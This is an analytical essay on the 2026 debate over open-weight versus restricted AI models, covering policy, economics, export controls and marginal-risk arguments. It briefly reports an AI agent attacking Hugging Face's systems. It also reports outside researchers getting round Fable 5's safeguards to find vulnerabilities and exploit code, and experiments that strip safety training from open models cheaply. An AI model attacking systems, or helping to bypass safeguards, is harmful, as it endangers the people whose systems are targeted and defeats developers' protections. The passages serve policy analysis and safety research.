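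Researchers objected within hours. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for everyone else's. Anthropic apologised and changed the policy within two days. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build, because users can probe it for weaknesses, and that a hidden one could be targeted more narrowly. Anthropic has kept the restriction but no longer hides it. The chat service now openly passes such requests to an older model, and software that calls Fable 5 directly gets a refusal with a reason. Konwinski's complaint that Anthropic's leaders "assumed the decision was theirs to make" applies to the restriction as well as the secrecy.

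On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern.

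Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then found in tests that many weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks.

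Anyone with a downloaded model could have kept working through both events, which is the best evidence supporters have for the value of holding weights. A day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Zhipu released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and cited the ban as proof that American models were unreliable, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. The losses were limited, though, because Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors stayed available throughout. Holding weights also protects users only partly, because a weaker model does not replace Fable 5, and a government that can restrict a service can try to restrict the publication of future weights.

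### Five arguments and the openness they need

The case for open research combines five arguments, which do not all require the same kind of release.

| Argument | What open weights provide | What data and code add |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should need permission to build | Freedom to run and adapt a model, within its licence | Freedom to change the training itself |
| More people find more errors | Tests of behaviour and internal calculations | A way to trace an error to its cause in training |
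| New researchers need training | Practice in studying and adapting finished models | Practice in pre-training |
| Rivals should be able to enter the market | Products and hosting services based on the model | Knowledge for building a competing model, but no chips |
| No one group should govern AI | Versions with different values | Knowledge of what shaped the original |

Open weights are enough for the argument about permission, as long as the licence is generous. DeepSeek and Qwen use standard licences that let anyone use, change and sell the models. Other developers add conditions. Lambert notes that Google's terms for its first three generations of Gemma models allowed it to restrict their use remotely, and that companies offering Kimi K3 as a service need a separate agreement once they pass a $20 million revenue threshold. A start-up can therefore build on such a model without asking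 anyone, but need permission once it succeeds. Courts have not yet tested many of these terms.

Open weights helped Hugging Face respond when an AI agent attacked its systems in July 2026. According to *Clement Delangue*, a collection of interviews with the company's chief executive, OpenAI later acknowledged responsibility for the attack. Hugging Face's staff wanted to analyse the attacker's code, but safeguards on closed American services blocked them. They were able to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, immediately, and it reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. A scheme that approves security teams in advance might also have solved the problem, but only for teams that had already applied.

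Konwinski writes, "Safety is not secrecy. Safety is error correction." Konwinski argues that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Open weights let outsiders run tests that the developer did not think of or did not want. But the cause of a fault often lies in the training data, which outsiders cannot see from the weights alone. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic made this point about GPT-4, saying that users who did not know its training data could not easily tell where it was safe to use.

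The Fable 5 case supports both sides. Outsiders found a weakness in a closed model, and Anthropic could correct it for every user at once. If the weights had been public, the correction would have reached only those who chose to install it. But the outsiders could test the model only because Anthropic let them use it, and Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in the system card. Konwinski cites aviation as an example, but aircraft makers keep many design details private, while public investigators publish reports on accidents. Requiring developers to report failures would be narrower than releasing weights and closer to that example, and Delangue has called for such a requirement for cyberattacks by AI agents.

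The strongest argument for full openness is that it helps train new researchers. People who subscribe to a closed model can learn to use AI, but they learn almost nothing about how to make it. Students can use Pythia, a fully open family of models in several sizes, to study how a model changes with scale. Meta published its engineers' logbook along with the 2022 model OPT, so readers could follow the training run as well as its result. Lambert, who came to language models as an outsider, gives training new researchers as one reason for building open models. Turing Post's *Hugging Face’s Clem Delangue* reports his forecast that the number of people who train, adapt and run models themselves will grow from a few million to tens of millions, perhaps 100 million.

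Small open models cannot teach people how to run tens of thousands of chips together for months, a skill mostly learned inside the companies that own or rent the chips. Scaling laws partly make up for this, since a method that works on small models often works on larger ones. Having more trained people would not by itself spread power, because the companies with the most compute could hire many of them. But if nobody publishes data and code, newcomers will depend on those companies for their training as well as their jobs.

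OpenAI's history shows how published research can help a newcomer enter the market. Google's researchers published the transformer, and OpenAI, a much smaller organisation, used it to become Google's main competitor in AI. OpenAI also needed a great deal of money for the compute that gave it the lead. Harrison and colleagues cite a 2020 profile that attributed most of OpenAI's breakthroughs to applying far more compute to techniques that other laboratories had developed.

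Open weights also make it easier to enter the market for those who sell products or hosting and never train a large model. Hugging Face (2026) reports that models from individual users and groups without a clear home country account for about half of all downloads on its platform. Many people outside the large companies are evidently making models that others want, although download counts don't show how much anyone uses a model or earns from it. Few of these developers could train a frontier model, so to enter the market they have to build on one that somebody else has paid for.

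The broadest argument is about government. LeCun argues that a society needs many AI assistants, just as it needs many newspapers, because none is neutral. Open weights allow this variety, since a publisher, a ministry or a university can train a model further to reflect its own language and values. But someone has to supply the original model, and in mid-2026 LeCun saw "no credible provider of open AI platforms from the West anymore", according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. That was too pessimistic, since Nvidia had released its Nemotron 3 Ultra in June and both OpenAI and Google had open-weight models. Still, the variety LeCun wants depends heavily on a few companies' willingness to keep releasing weights.

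LeCun's answer is Project Tapestry, in which countries, universities and companies would train one shared model. Each participant would train on its own data and hardware and share only the resulting parameters, so the data would never leave its owner. Participants could then adapt the shared model as they liked. The project held its first workshop in Paris in May 2026. If it works, it will spread control over both how a model is made and how it is used, which no release by a single company can do.

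A developer that publishes weights is also making a decision for everyone. Konwinski asks what entitles Anthropic to decide who may do frontier research, but the same question applies to any company that releases a powerful model nobody can recall. Supporters can reply that a release lets many people make later decisions, while a closed model reserves them for its owner. That reply works for models whose misuse society can absorb. For more dangerous models, a legislature or regulator would have a better claim to decide than either kind of company. The June shutdown weakens the case for leaving the decision to government, because the government acted within days, without publishing detailed reasons, on evidence that Anthropic disputes.

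### The comparison with the internet

Konwinski's main historical example is the internet. In this account, telecommunications and computing companies had good reason to make it a closed system they controlled, but it stayed open because of choices made by individuals. Vint Cerf helped develop protocols, the shared rules by which different networks exchange data, and Tim Berners-Lee later designed the web so that anyone could build on it. People could then start businesses without asking a network owner for permission, which led to whole industries that no single company could have planned.

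LeCun compares AI to web infrastructure in the late 1990s, when a company that wanted to run a website bought expensive machines with proprietary operating systems from suppliers such as Sun Microsystems. Within a few years, cheap standard hardware and open-source software replaced them. LeCun expects the same to happen in AI because customers prefer platforms that are cheaper, more secure and easier to run locally.

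These comparisons show that openness at the base of a technology can let many people innovate on top of it, and that companies do not always get the closed system they want. But they fit AI less well on cost. A protocol is a set of rules that a small group can write and any engineer can implement. It becomes more useful as more people adopt it, so even a reluctant company gains by joining. A finished AI model is cheap to copy, but somebody must first spend billions of dollars to make it, and a company that gives it away may lose the sales that would have paid for it.

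The expense of training a frontier model also recurs. The core internet protocols that Cerf helped design have been in use since 1983, whereas Zhipu released GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. A community that receives one excellent open model will soon need another, and it cannot produce the next one by making small improvements to the last, which is how volunteers developed the Linux operating system. Programmers around the world can write separate parts of Linux on ordinary computers, but training a frontier model usually requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. It is not yet known whether projects such as Tapestry can loosen that requirement at the largest scale.

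A further difficulty is that one layer of a technology can be open while the next is highly concentrated. Konwinski lists cloud computing among the industries that grew from the open internet protocols. The companies that came to lead it include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are now among the largest owners of AI compute. The open internet made their rise possible and didn't prevent their dominance.

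The comparison with protocols works better for methods than for models. A published technique such as the transformer resembles a protocol because it is easy to copy, many people can improve it, and one person's use doesn't interfere with anyone else's. Konwinski seems aware of the difference, because the essay calls for a research commons with its own large supply of compute and does not rely on companies to give their models away.

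### The open-weights letter

The dispute reached Washington in July 2026, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The model came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Twenty-five companies and organisations responded on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Many of them sell chips, cloud services or software that open models make more valuable.

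The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect more competition among model developers, chip makers, cloud companies and application developers. They also expect customers to keep control of their data and be able to change suppliers. The signatories concede that nobody can take back released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

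They ask the government to widen access to compute for start-ups and researchers, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want the law to deal separately with unlawful ways of extracting value from closed models. The letter gives no figures for these effects. Its safety argument relies heavily on the record of open-source software, which fits fully open models better than open-weight ones because users of open-source software can read the source code.

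OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined the first 25 signatories over the following weekend. By 3 August the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon but not Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban on open weights but rejected the claim that they necessarily make AI safer.

So many competitors could agree on the letter partly because it commits them to little. It defends a developer's right to release weights but does not require signatories to release their own, or to publish training data, code or methods. OpenAI and Google could sign it and keep their strongest models closed. The right to release may be enough for people who want to run or adapt a model, provided some developers keep releasing weights. Students who want to learn how to build a frontier model would gain much more from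 the kind of publication that OpenAI promised in 2015, but the letter does not call for any company to resume it.

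## The view that open release leaves power where it is

Critics of open release think that companies give up little power when they publish a model's weights. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) argue in *Open (For Business)* that a few large companies would still own the chips, cloud services and products that people need to use the model. They published a later version in Nature in 2024. They call openness necessary for sharing control of AI more widely, but object to treating it as sufficient, because politicians who believe that open models already spread power may see less need to regulate the companies.

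In their account, openness lets outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model but does not give them the means to build a comparable one from scratch. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) likewise describe AI as a stack of components, from compute to labour, that different parties control. A company can therefore open one component and earn its money from a closed one that people need to use with it.

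### What a release changes, from chips to customers

An open release spares users the cost of training the model, but they still need chips to run it, and the release does not change who owns those chips. In 2023 Widder and colleagues expected almost any large service built on an open model to rent its hardware from one of a few cloud companies. Smaller users now have more choice. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis' index, and the best that fits on one GPU scores 23 below. A business can own all the hardware it needs to run a fairly capable model, though it will probably buy it from Nvidia.

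Chips also need software. Most developers train models with CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary system, which supports only Nvidia's chips. On top of it they use open-source frameworks, mainly PyTorch from Meta and TensorFlow from Google. Widder and colleagues argue that even the open frameworks favour their makers. Google designed TensorFlow to work smoothly with the TPUs it rents out, and in 2023 three of PyTorch's four lead contributors worked for Meta and the fourth had worked there before. Publishing weights leaves CUDA closed, but it lets a rival chip maker adapt a strong model to its own hardware without permission. Chinese developers of open models also have reason to avoid Nvidia's software. *Open-Source Speed Demon* cites reports that DeepSeek trained a forthcoming model entirely on Huawei's chips, using Huawei's alternative to CUDA.

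Anyone can download large collections of text, such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, but turning them into good training data takes much more work. The makers of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, combined 498 datasets and filtered them partly by hand. A model's weights reveal little of this work and do not include records of how people use the model. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed service collects its users' questions and corrections in one place, while the same information about an open model is scattered among everyone who runs it.

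Tan and colleagues see a growing version of this problem in coding agents. The best agents cost much less through a subscription to the company's own software than through an open tool billed per request, so many open-source programmers use the company's software. It can record their instructions, error messages and final corrections, which may help improve a closed model even though the programmers are writing free software. Tan and colleagues do not measure how much of this material companies train on, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

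Releasing a model openly does little for the people who label data and rank answers. OpenAI used the outsourcing firm Sama to hire workers in Kenya, who read disturbing text for low pay so that OpenAI's models could learn to avoid producing it. Companies rarely describe this work, even when they call a model open, and Widder and colleagues note that hardly anyone criticises the omission as a lack of openness. Later developers can build on a released model without paying for the same work again, but the workers get no share of that saving and no say in how people use the model.

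Distribution is the hardest resource for a new company to copy. Google can put its model into Search and Microsoft can put one into Office, where people will use it without choosing it. A competitor with open weights has a model to offer but still has to find customers. Mozilla found that 79% of the developers it surveyed used open models, but only 51% had put one into a finished product or service, compared with 63% for closed models. SlashData, which ran the survey, blamed a lack of mature tools and support. Still, half of the developers managed it, so a lack of distribution makes competing harder but not impossible.

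### Why a company gives a model away

Complements are products that people use together, such as printers and ink. When printers get cheaper, people buy more ink. Models and computing power are also complements, so a seller of computing power can gain from making models free.

Suppose one company sells a model, another sells the compute to run it, and neither has a competitor. If the model costs *m* dollars per task and the compute costs *h*, customers buy

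$$Q = 12 - m - h$$

million tasks. Ignoring running costs, the compute seller earns the most by charging h = (12 − m)/2, and the model seller by charging m = (12 − h)/2. Both conditions hold when each charges $4. If somebody gives away an equally good model, *m* is zero and the compute seller does best at $6.

| | Model sold separately | Model given away |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the model per task | $4 | $0 |
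| Price of the compute per task | $4 | $6 |
| Total price per task | $8 | $6 |
| Tasks sold | 4 million | 6 million |
| Compute seller's revenue | $16 million | $36 million |

Customers pay a quarter less, and the compute seller earns more than twice as much. The seller could spend up to $20 million building the free model and still earn more than before. This outcome assumes that the seller has no competitors. If many companies sold compute, competition would hold the price down and customers would keep most of the saving. Whether an open release mostly benefits customers or a supplier therefore depends on how concentrated the market is for the complement, in this case compute.

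Software companies have used this strategy for decades. In 1999 IBM invested $1 billion in the free operating system Linux, partly to weaken Microsoft. A release can also set a standard. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in 2023 that PyTorch had been very valuable to Meta because its wide use among developers made their work easier to fit into Meta's products.

Companies that release their models openly also benefit from improvements made by outsiders. Within a week of Meta sharing its first LLaMA model with researchers, someone leaked the weights, and programmers around the world began to adapt them. A Google engineer wrote in a leaked memo that Meta had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor". Other companies can also profit from an open release. Amazon built its own version of MongoDB, a popular open-source database, and sold it as a cloud service.

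Openness can bring lighter regulation. While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google, Microsoft's GitHub and a trade group representing IBM and Oracle argued that the rules would harm open-source development. The computer scientist Zeerak Talat objected that an exemption for open models could hurt small companies, because the duty to comply would fall on those that adapt a model instead of the large company that trained it.

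These rewards have not always been enough to keep companies releasing open models. Tan and colleagues cite a report that Llama 4 would be the last of Meta's open family as the company turned to closed models. Lambert, in *Interconnects*, writes that very few businesses have a real financial reason to build open models. He adds that the strategy usually used to explain Llama, turning a complement into a cheap commodity, is hard to keep up. If the free labour had been worth as much to Meta as the memo suggested, Meta would have had good reason to continue.

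### What chip and cloud companies gain

Nvidia has the clearest commercial reason to release models. In Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, Catanzaro, a vice-president at the company, calls its Nemotron programme "a business decision" and denies that charity explains it. Nvidia has to know years ahead which calculations its chips should speed up, but its customers keep their most useful findings secret. Training its own models lets it find out. NVIDIA's *Open Secret* gives the example of a format that stores each parameter in only four bits during training. The company discovered this format through Nemotron, and it is influencing the design of later chips.

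That explains why Nvidia builds models, but not why it publishes them. Catanzaro says Nvidia publishes them because it can sell more when more people develop AI. Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* adds that Nvidia wants customers to build their own models instead of buying from Anthropic or OpenAI. Lambert (2026) gives a defensive reason, which is that a few very large customers could design their own chips and cut Nvidia's profits. Google already designs its own TPUs, and Amazon its own Trainium chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) points out that an organisation running open weights on its own machines has no in-house chips to use instead of Nvidia's.

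Nvidia therefore gains if power is spread among its customers, as long as they all keep buying its chips. It has also used Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss to improve Nemotron or its datasets. Outside researchers benefit from Nvidia's work too. Lambert told Catanzaro that Nvidia's published datasets were among the few sources Ai2's researchers looked at when they revised their own post-training. Critics are right to doubt the company's generosity, but a release made out of self-interest can be just as useful to a university.

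Cloud companies have a more mixed interest. They can rent computing power to anyone who runs an open model, but several also sell access to closed ones. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, released its own open model, Ergo, in late 2026. Lambert and Brand discuss the release as a surprise. Amazon can earn money whether customers choose Claude or an open model, as long as they run it in Amazon's data centres.

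A company's interest in openness does not guarantee future releases. Jensen Huang, who led the open-weights campaign as Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November 2026. Lambert calls the resignation a major setback for American open models, even though Nvidia's financial reasons for supporting them have not changed.

### What open releases leave out

Most releases contain less than the word "open" suggests. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. As Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) explain, it requires code, parameters and information about the data. Developers may keep some of the data private, but they have to describe it well enough for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable releases in August 2026 and found that none included this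 data recipe.

Some developers do publish their data. In the same work, Mozilla praises a Swiss national model released with its weights, data and training code. Ai2 and EleutherAI also publish their data, and Nvidia released datasets and recipes with its Nemotron 3 Nano model in December 2025. Mozilla's finding depends on which sixteen releases it considered notable and how strictly it judged them. Beside its count, Mozilla also lists the ten points of the older software definition, none of which concerns training data, so a release could meet all ten and still fail the AI definition.

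The count does confirm Widder and colleagues' complaint that companies use "open" for very different things. This matters when a law gives open models special treatment. For example, if a government exempted every downloadable model from a duty to document its data, the exemption would cover even the developers who had documented the least.

### The case for public AI

Tan and colleagues conclude that open models need support from public institutions. They compare AI to a library that keeps growing until readers can't find anything without hiring a guide. The books are still free, but only people who can afford a guide can use them. Similarly, model weights are free to copy, but someone has to pay for the hardware, maintenance and further training that make them useful.

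Under a proposal called public AI, governments would pay for data, post-training and inference as well as pre-training. Researchers, local communities and others without large budgets could then use and adapt competitive models. Universities, national laboratories, non-profits and other bodies accountable to the public would host the models. Private companies would make commitments on openness, safety and community control, either voluntarily or by law.

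Tan and colleagues consider and reject five alternatives.

| Alternative | Their reply |
|---|---|
| The market already makes good AI cheap | Companies can withdraw it, as Alibaba did with the free version of its Qwen Code tool in April 2026 |
| Open source will catch up if people are patient | Well-funded companies trained most of the strongest open models |
| Commercial hosting of open models already works | Hosts and licences can change, so current availability is no guarantee |
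| Governments should regulate instead | Rules can prevent harm but do not give anyone a usable model |
| Public projects are wasteful and easy to capture | Public institutions produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope |

Download figures give some support to their reply about patience. In late January 2026, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had about 6 million downloads a month, compared with 900,000 for Pythia and 170,000 for Olmo 3 7B. Tan and colleagues offer CLAP, a model linking sound and text, as evidence that public support can change this. The non-profit LAION developed it with public supercomputers, and it had 14 million downloads a month. CLAP shows that public computing can support widely used tools, but it is small and specialised, so it doesn't show that a public body could match a frontier language model.

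The answer on waste is the weakest. Anyone can make public projects look good by choosing three famous successes, and even Hubble went into orbit with a faulty mirror that astronauts had to correct. Tan and colleagues argue more convincingly that governments already spend money on AI and could use that money to buy on terms that serve the public. For example, a ministry could require a supplier to allow independent audits.

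Public funding would not necessarily reduce the power of the chip and cloud companies. Widder and colleagues observe that public computing schemes usually rent from the largest cloud providers, with France's Jean Zay supercomputer as a rare exception. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Meta and other companies building on open models would benefit if governments paid for inference. In the worked example above, a subsidy for customers would also increase the compute seller's revenue. Public AI could still change who makes the decisions, since a university consortium that buys Nvidia's chips chooses its own training data, languages and terms of use.

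In an essay for OpenUK, Anastasia Stasenko, who runs the AI company Pleias, compares dependence on corporate releases to "a tenancy". The comparison is too harsh for models that people already hold, since nobody can take those copies back, but it fits their dependence on a company for the next one. As an alternative, Stasenko proposes a licence that would keep modified versions open and make commercial hosts pay a share of their revenue towards the next model. Users would govern the project as a cooperative. For the licence to work, the model would have to be good enough that hosts would rather pay than use a free one from DeepSeek or Nvidia.

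### Competition law and data protection

Competition law can stop a dominant supplier from abusing its position, but publishing weights and public funding do not. Google released its Android phone system as open-source software in 2007, and the European Commission later fined the company for restricting competition. Widder and colleagues put the fine at $4.3 billion. Phone makers could use the Android code freely, but those who wanted Google's app store also had to install its search engine and browser. The Commission objected to conditions like these, which the code's open licence did not remove.

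The UK Competition and Markets Authority reached a similar view of the market in 2022. It said Android's licence had encouraged competition among apps but had not made it easier to develop a new phone system, and customers still found it hard to switch between Android and iOS. In much the same way, open weights help people make products based on a model, but the markets for chips and cloud services may stay as concentrated as before. Authorities could act if a chip maker gave scarce chips only to customers who avoided its rivals, or if a cloud company made it needlessly expensive to leave.

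Thibault Schrepel and Alex Pentland proposed exempting "open source and open access" AI from competition law so that its developers could share costs and knowledge. Widder and colleagues reply that "open access" could cover any model offered through a paid online service, which would exempt almost the whole industry. A narrower exemption for joint training by universities or small developers would avoid that problem.

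Competition law is slow. Google was still appealing against its fine in December 2022, fifteen years after it released Android, and an AI market can change completely in far less time. The law also deals with abuses more easily than with high costs, since a court can cancel an unfair contract but can't make a frontier training run affordable.

Data protection deals with a different source of power, the data that companies collect from their users. Tan and colleagues argue that people who use AI for free may give up their data in exchange, and often have little idea how long a company keeps it or whether it trains on it. The law could require companies to ask before training on users' conversations, explain what they keep and delete it on request. European law already gives people some of these rights over personal data. Extending them to the working records of coding agents would weaken the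 advantage that closed services get from their users, even if no company published its model weights.

But openness can conflict with privacy. A fully open release includes training data, which may contain personal information or material that a community does not want others to exploit. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, keeps its language recordings under a guardianship licence because it fears that unrestricted release would mostly benefit richer outsiders. Publishing a description of such data would let others judge a model without giving them the recordings.

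### Which of the critics' claims survive

Widder and colleagues were too pessimistic when they wrote in 2023 that openness does not lower the cost of deploying large systems. Carey reports in *Mozilla Report* that the price of running a model as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens over the three years to 2026, and that Mozilla attributes the fall largely to open weights. Open weights can push prices down because any company can host them, so a host that charges far more than its costs will lose customers to another.

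It is less clear how much of the fall came from open weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* puts the drop in the cost of running open models at between six-fold and fifty-fold over three years. Mozilla's longer series shows a fall of about sixty-fold in 45 months. If chip performance per dollar grew by 49% a year over those 45 months, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2023, better chips would account for a fall of about 4.5-fold. More efficient models could explain much of the rest, and OpenAI was also cutting its prices. DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times in August 2026, so low prices are not guaranteed. But when the developer of an open-weight model raises its prices, customers can look for another host or run the model themselves.

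Mozilla's revenue figures support both sides. Open models account for about a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue. If both figures cover the same market, open models bring in about a twelfth as much revenue as closed ones for the same amount of use. Mozilla regrets that so little money returns to the developers, which makes the next release harder to fund, but the missing revenue is mostly money that users have saved.

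Running models locally has also been a substantial gain, because it keeps sensitive records private regardless of data protection law. Researchers benefit even without suitable hardware, because the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American shared research service, lets them experiment remotely on the internal calculations of large open-weight models.

Open release lets outsiders study a model, but it does not guarantee that anyone will. Widder and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, the free encryption software that protected about two-thirds of the world's websites. Anyone could read the code, but the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations, and nobody found the flaw in time. AI models are harder to check than ordinary code, because reading the weights does not show what a model will do. The critics are right that outside scrutiny requires money as well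 as access.

Their central claim also holds. Open weights do not give anyone the chips to build a frontier model, and they do not remove the advantages Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have in reaching customers. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, foresees two tiers, with adaptable models spread throughout the economy while a small circle of companies builds the most advanced ones. This describes the market fairly but underrates what people gain in the lower tier. The small circle is also less American than the critics assumed. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

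Widder and colleagues go too far when they warn that relying on open AI alone could make things "far worse". If DeepSeek, Nvidia and others stopped publishing weights, the same companies would still own the chips, and their customers would have fewer alternatives. The warning is reasonable only where a government treats openness as a substitute for other measures, for example by exempting a dominant company from competition law because it publishes some of its models.

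## The view that the most capable models should stay restricted

Widder and colleagues complain that publishing a model's weights changes too little, but supporters of restricted access worry that publishing the weights of the most capable models could help people carry out major cyberattacks or make biological weapons. These supporters want only approved or monitored users to work with such models. Few of them object to open weights in general.

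The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an early version of the case in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Bostrom expected openness to do mostly good in the short and medium term, but worried about a later race to build superintelligent AI. If competitors can copy the leading developer's methods, its lead shrinks, and it can hardly slow down for safety work without being overtaken. Bostrom also thought openness would make a small group less likely to keep AI's benefits for itself. He favoured partial openness, which lets outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and examine its plans.

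By 2023 the model weights had become the main concern. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger and colleagues advised against unrestricted release of the most capable systems. According to Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Seger and colleagues proposed staged release and gated access to keep many of the benefits of openness.

### What nobody can take back

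A developer can open a closed model later, but can't recall weights it has published. This is a reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. If three months of testing show that the model is harmless, the public has lost three months of use, whereas a dangerous model, once published, can do harm for as long as people find it useful. But waiting can also do permanent damage, for example if defenders could have used the model to stop an attack.

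A model refuses harmful requests because its developer trained it to, and further training can undo that. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of compute. Another team removed safety training with only about 100 examples. Zhan and colleagues did the same to a closed model through its owner's fine-tuning service. Closed models are therefore vulnerable too, but their owners can detect the attempt and block the customer.

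Most people who misuse an open-weight model won't need to know how to remove its safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that one professional team can remove them and upload the altered model for everyone else. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), the maker of GLM-5.2. Zhipu's business depends on open weights, which makes its warning more persuasive than a competitor's would be. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models take so much compute to run and retrain that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. That barrier may not last long, since as of August 2025 models that fit on consumer GPUs matched frontier performance within a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

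The most durable protection so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues report that models trained this way resist later tampering far better than models patched after training, and do no worse on unrelated tasks. "Unlearning" methods try to make a finished model forget something, but researchers have defeated leading versions by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering the training data doesn't help if a user supplies the missing information in a document or through a search tool. It is also likely to work better for biology than for hacking, because much of what an attacker needs to know about software is also useful to ordinary programmers.

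Bengio and colleagues also list irreversibility, removable safeguards and unmonitored use as the distinctive problems of open weights. They don't conclude that developers should stop releasing open weights. Tse and colleagues note that Bengio's group thinks the benefits may outweigh the added risk.

### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic, the most prominent company on this side of the debate, published its position three days after the open-weights letter (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). In the statement, Amodei denies that the company has ever advocated banning open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

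Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. This has little to do with open weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret for its army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they act against their developers' intentions. He thinks open-weight models may carry more risk here. But banning American businesses from using them wouldn't help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning such attacks.

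Anthropic supports three other measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling.
- Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

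Amodei thinks that the testing would have to be global to work and that China might cooperate because it too has reason to fear AI-made biological weapons.

The third measure could block the release of particular open-weight models even without a general ban. The owner of a hosted model that fails a test can add safeguards and try again. With open weights, a tester has to assume that someone will remove the safeguards, so the model itself would have to lack the dangerous ability. If passing became a condition of release, developers might be unable to publish the most capable weights until someone invents safeguards that withstand attempts to remove them. Amodei hopes research will provide such safeguards and wants testing to determine how much extra risk open models pose. People who accuse Anthropic of seeking a ban are wrong about its stated position, but they have reason to ask what would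 happen to an open model that failed.

Amodei accepts much of the letter's economic case, but not the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. In cybersecurity, by contrast, a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within hours.

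### How much harm an open model adds

An open model may help a criminal, but so may a search engine, a textbook or a closed model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues argue that policymakers should look at marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow. An analyst therefore has to identify a specific threat, ask how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and only then estimate what the model changes. A simple version of that last step is

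$$\text{added harm} = N \times (p_1 - p_0) \times H$$

The harm a model adds depends on how many people attempt an attack, how much the model raises their chance of success, and how much harm each success does. If 1,000 people try and the model raises their chance from 1% to 1.5%, five more of them succeed. Society can absorb five more cases of credit-card fraud but not five more pandemics. Evidence that a model helps only slightly may therefore justify releasing it when the threat is fraud, but not when the threat is a biological weapon.

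The result depends heavily on the choice of p₀. A closed model belongs in the comparison only to the extent that attackers can get past its safeguards. If each release is compared with the previous open model, risk can build up without any single step looking serious. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% raise it by 63% in total. Bengio and colleagues give the same warning.

Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that existing research was too weak to establish the marginal risk of open models. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with other tools. According to Toh and Jain, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but recommended that the government prepare to act if capabilities grew.

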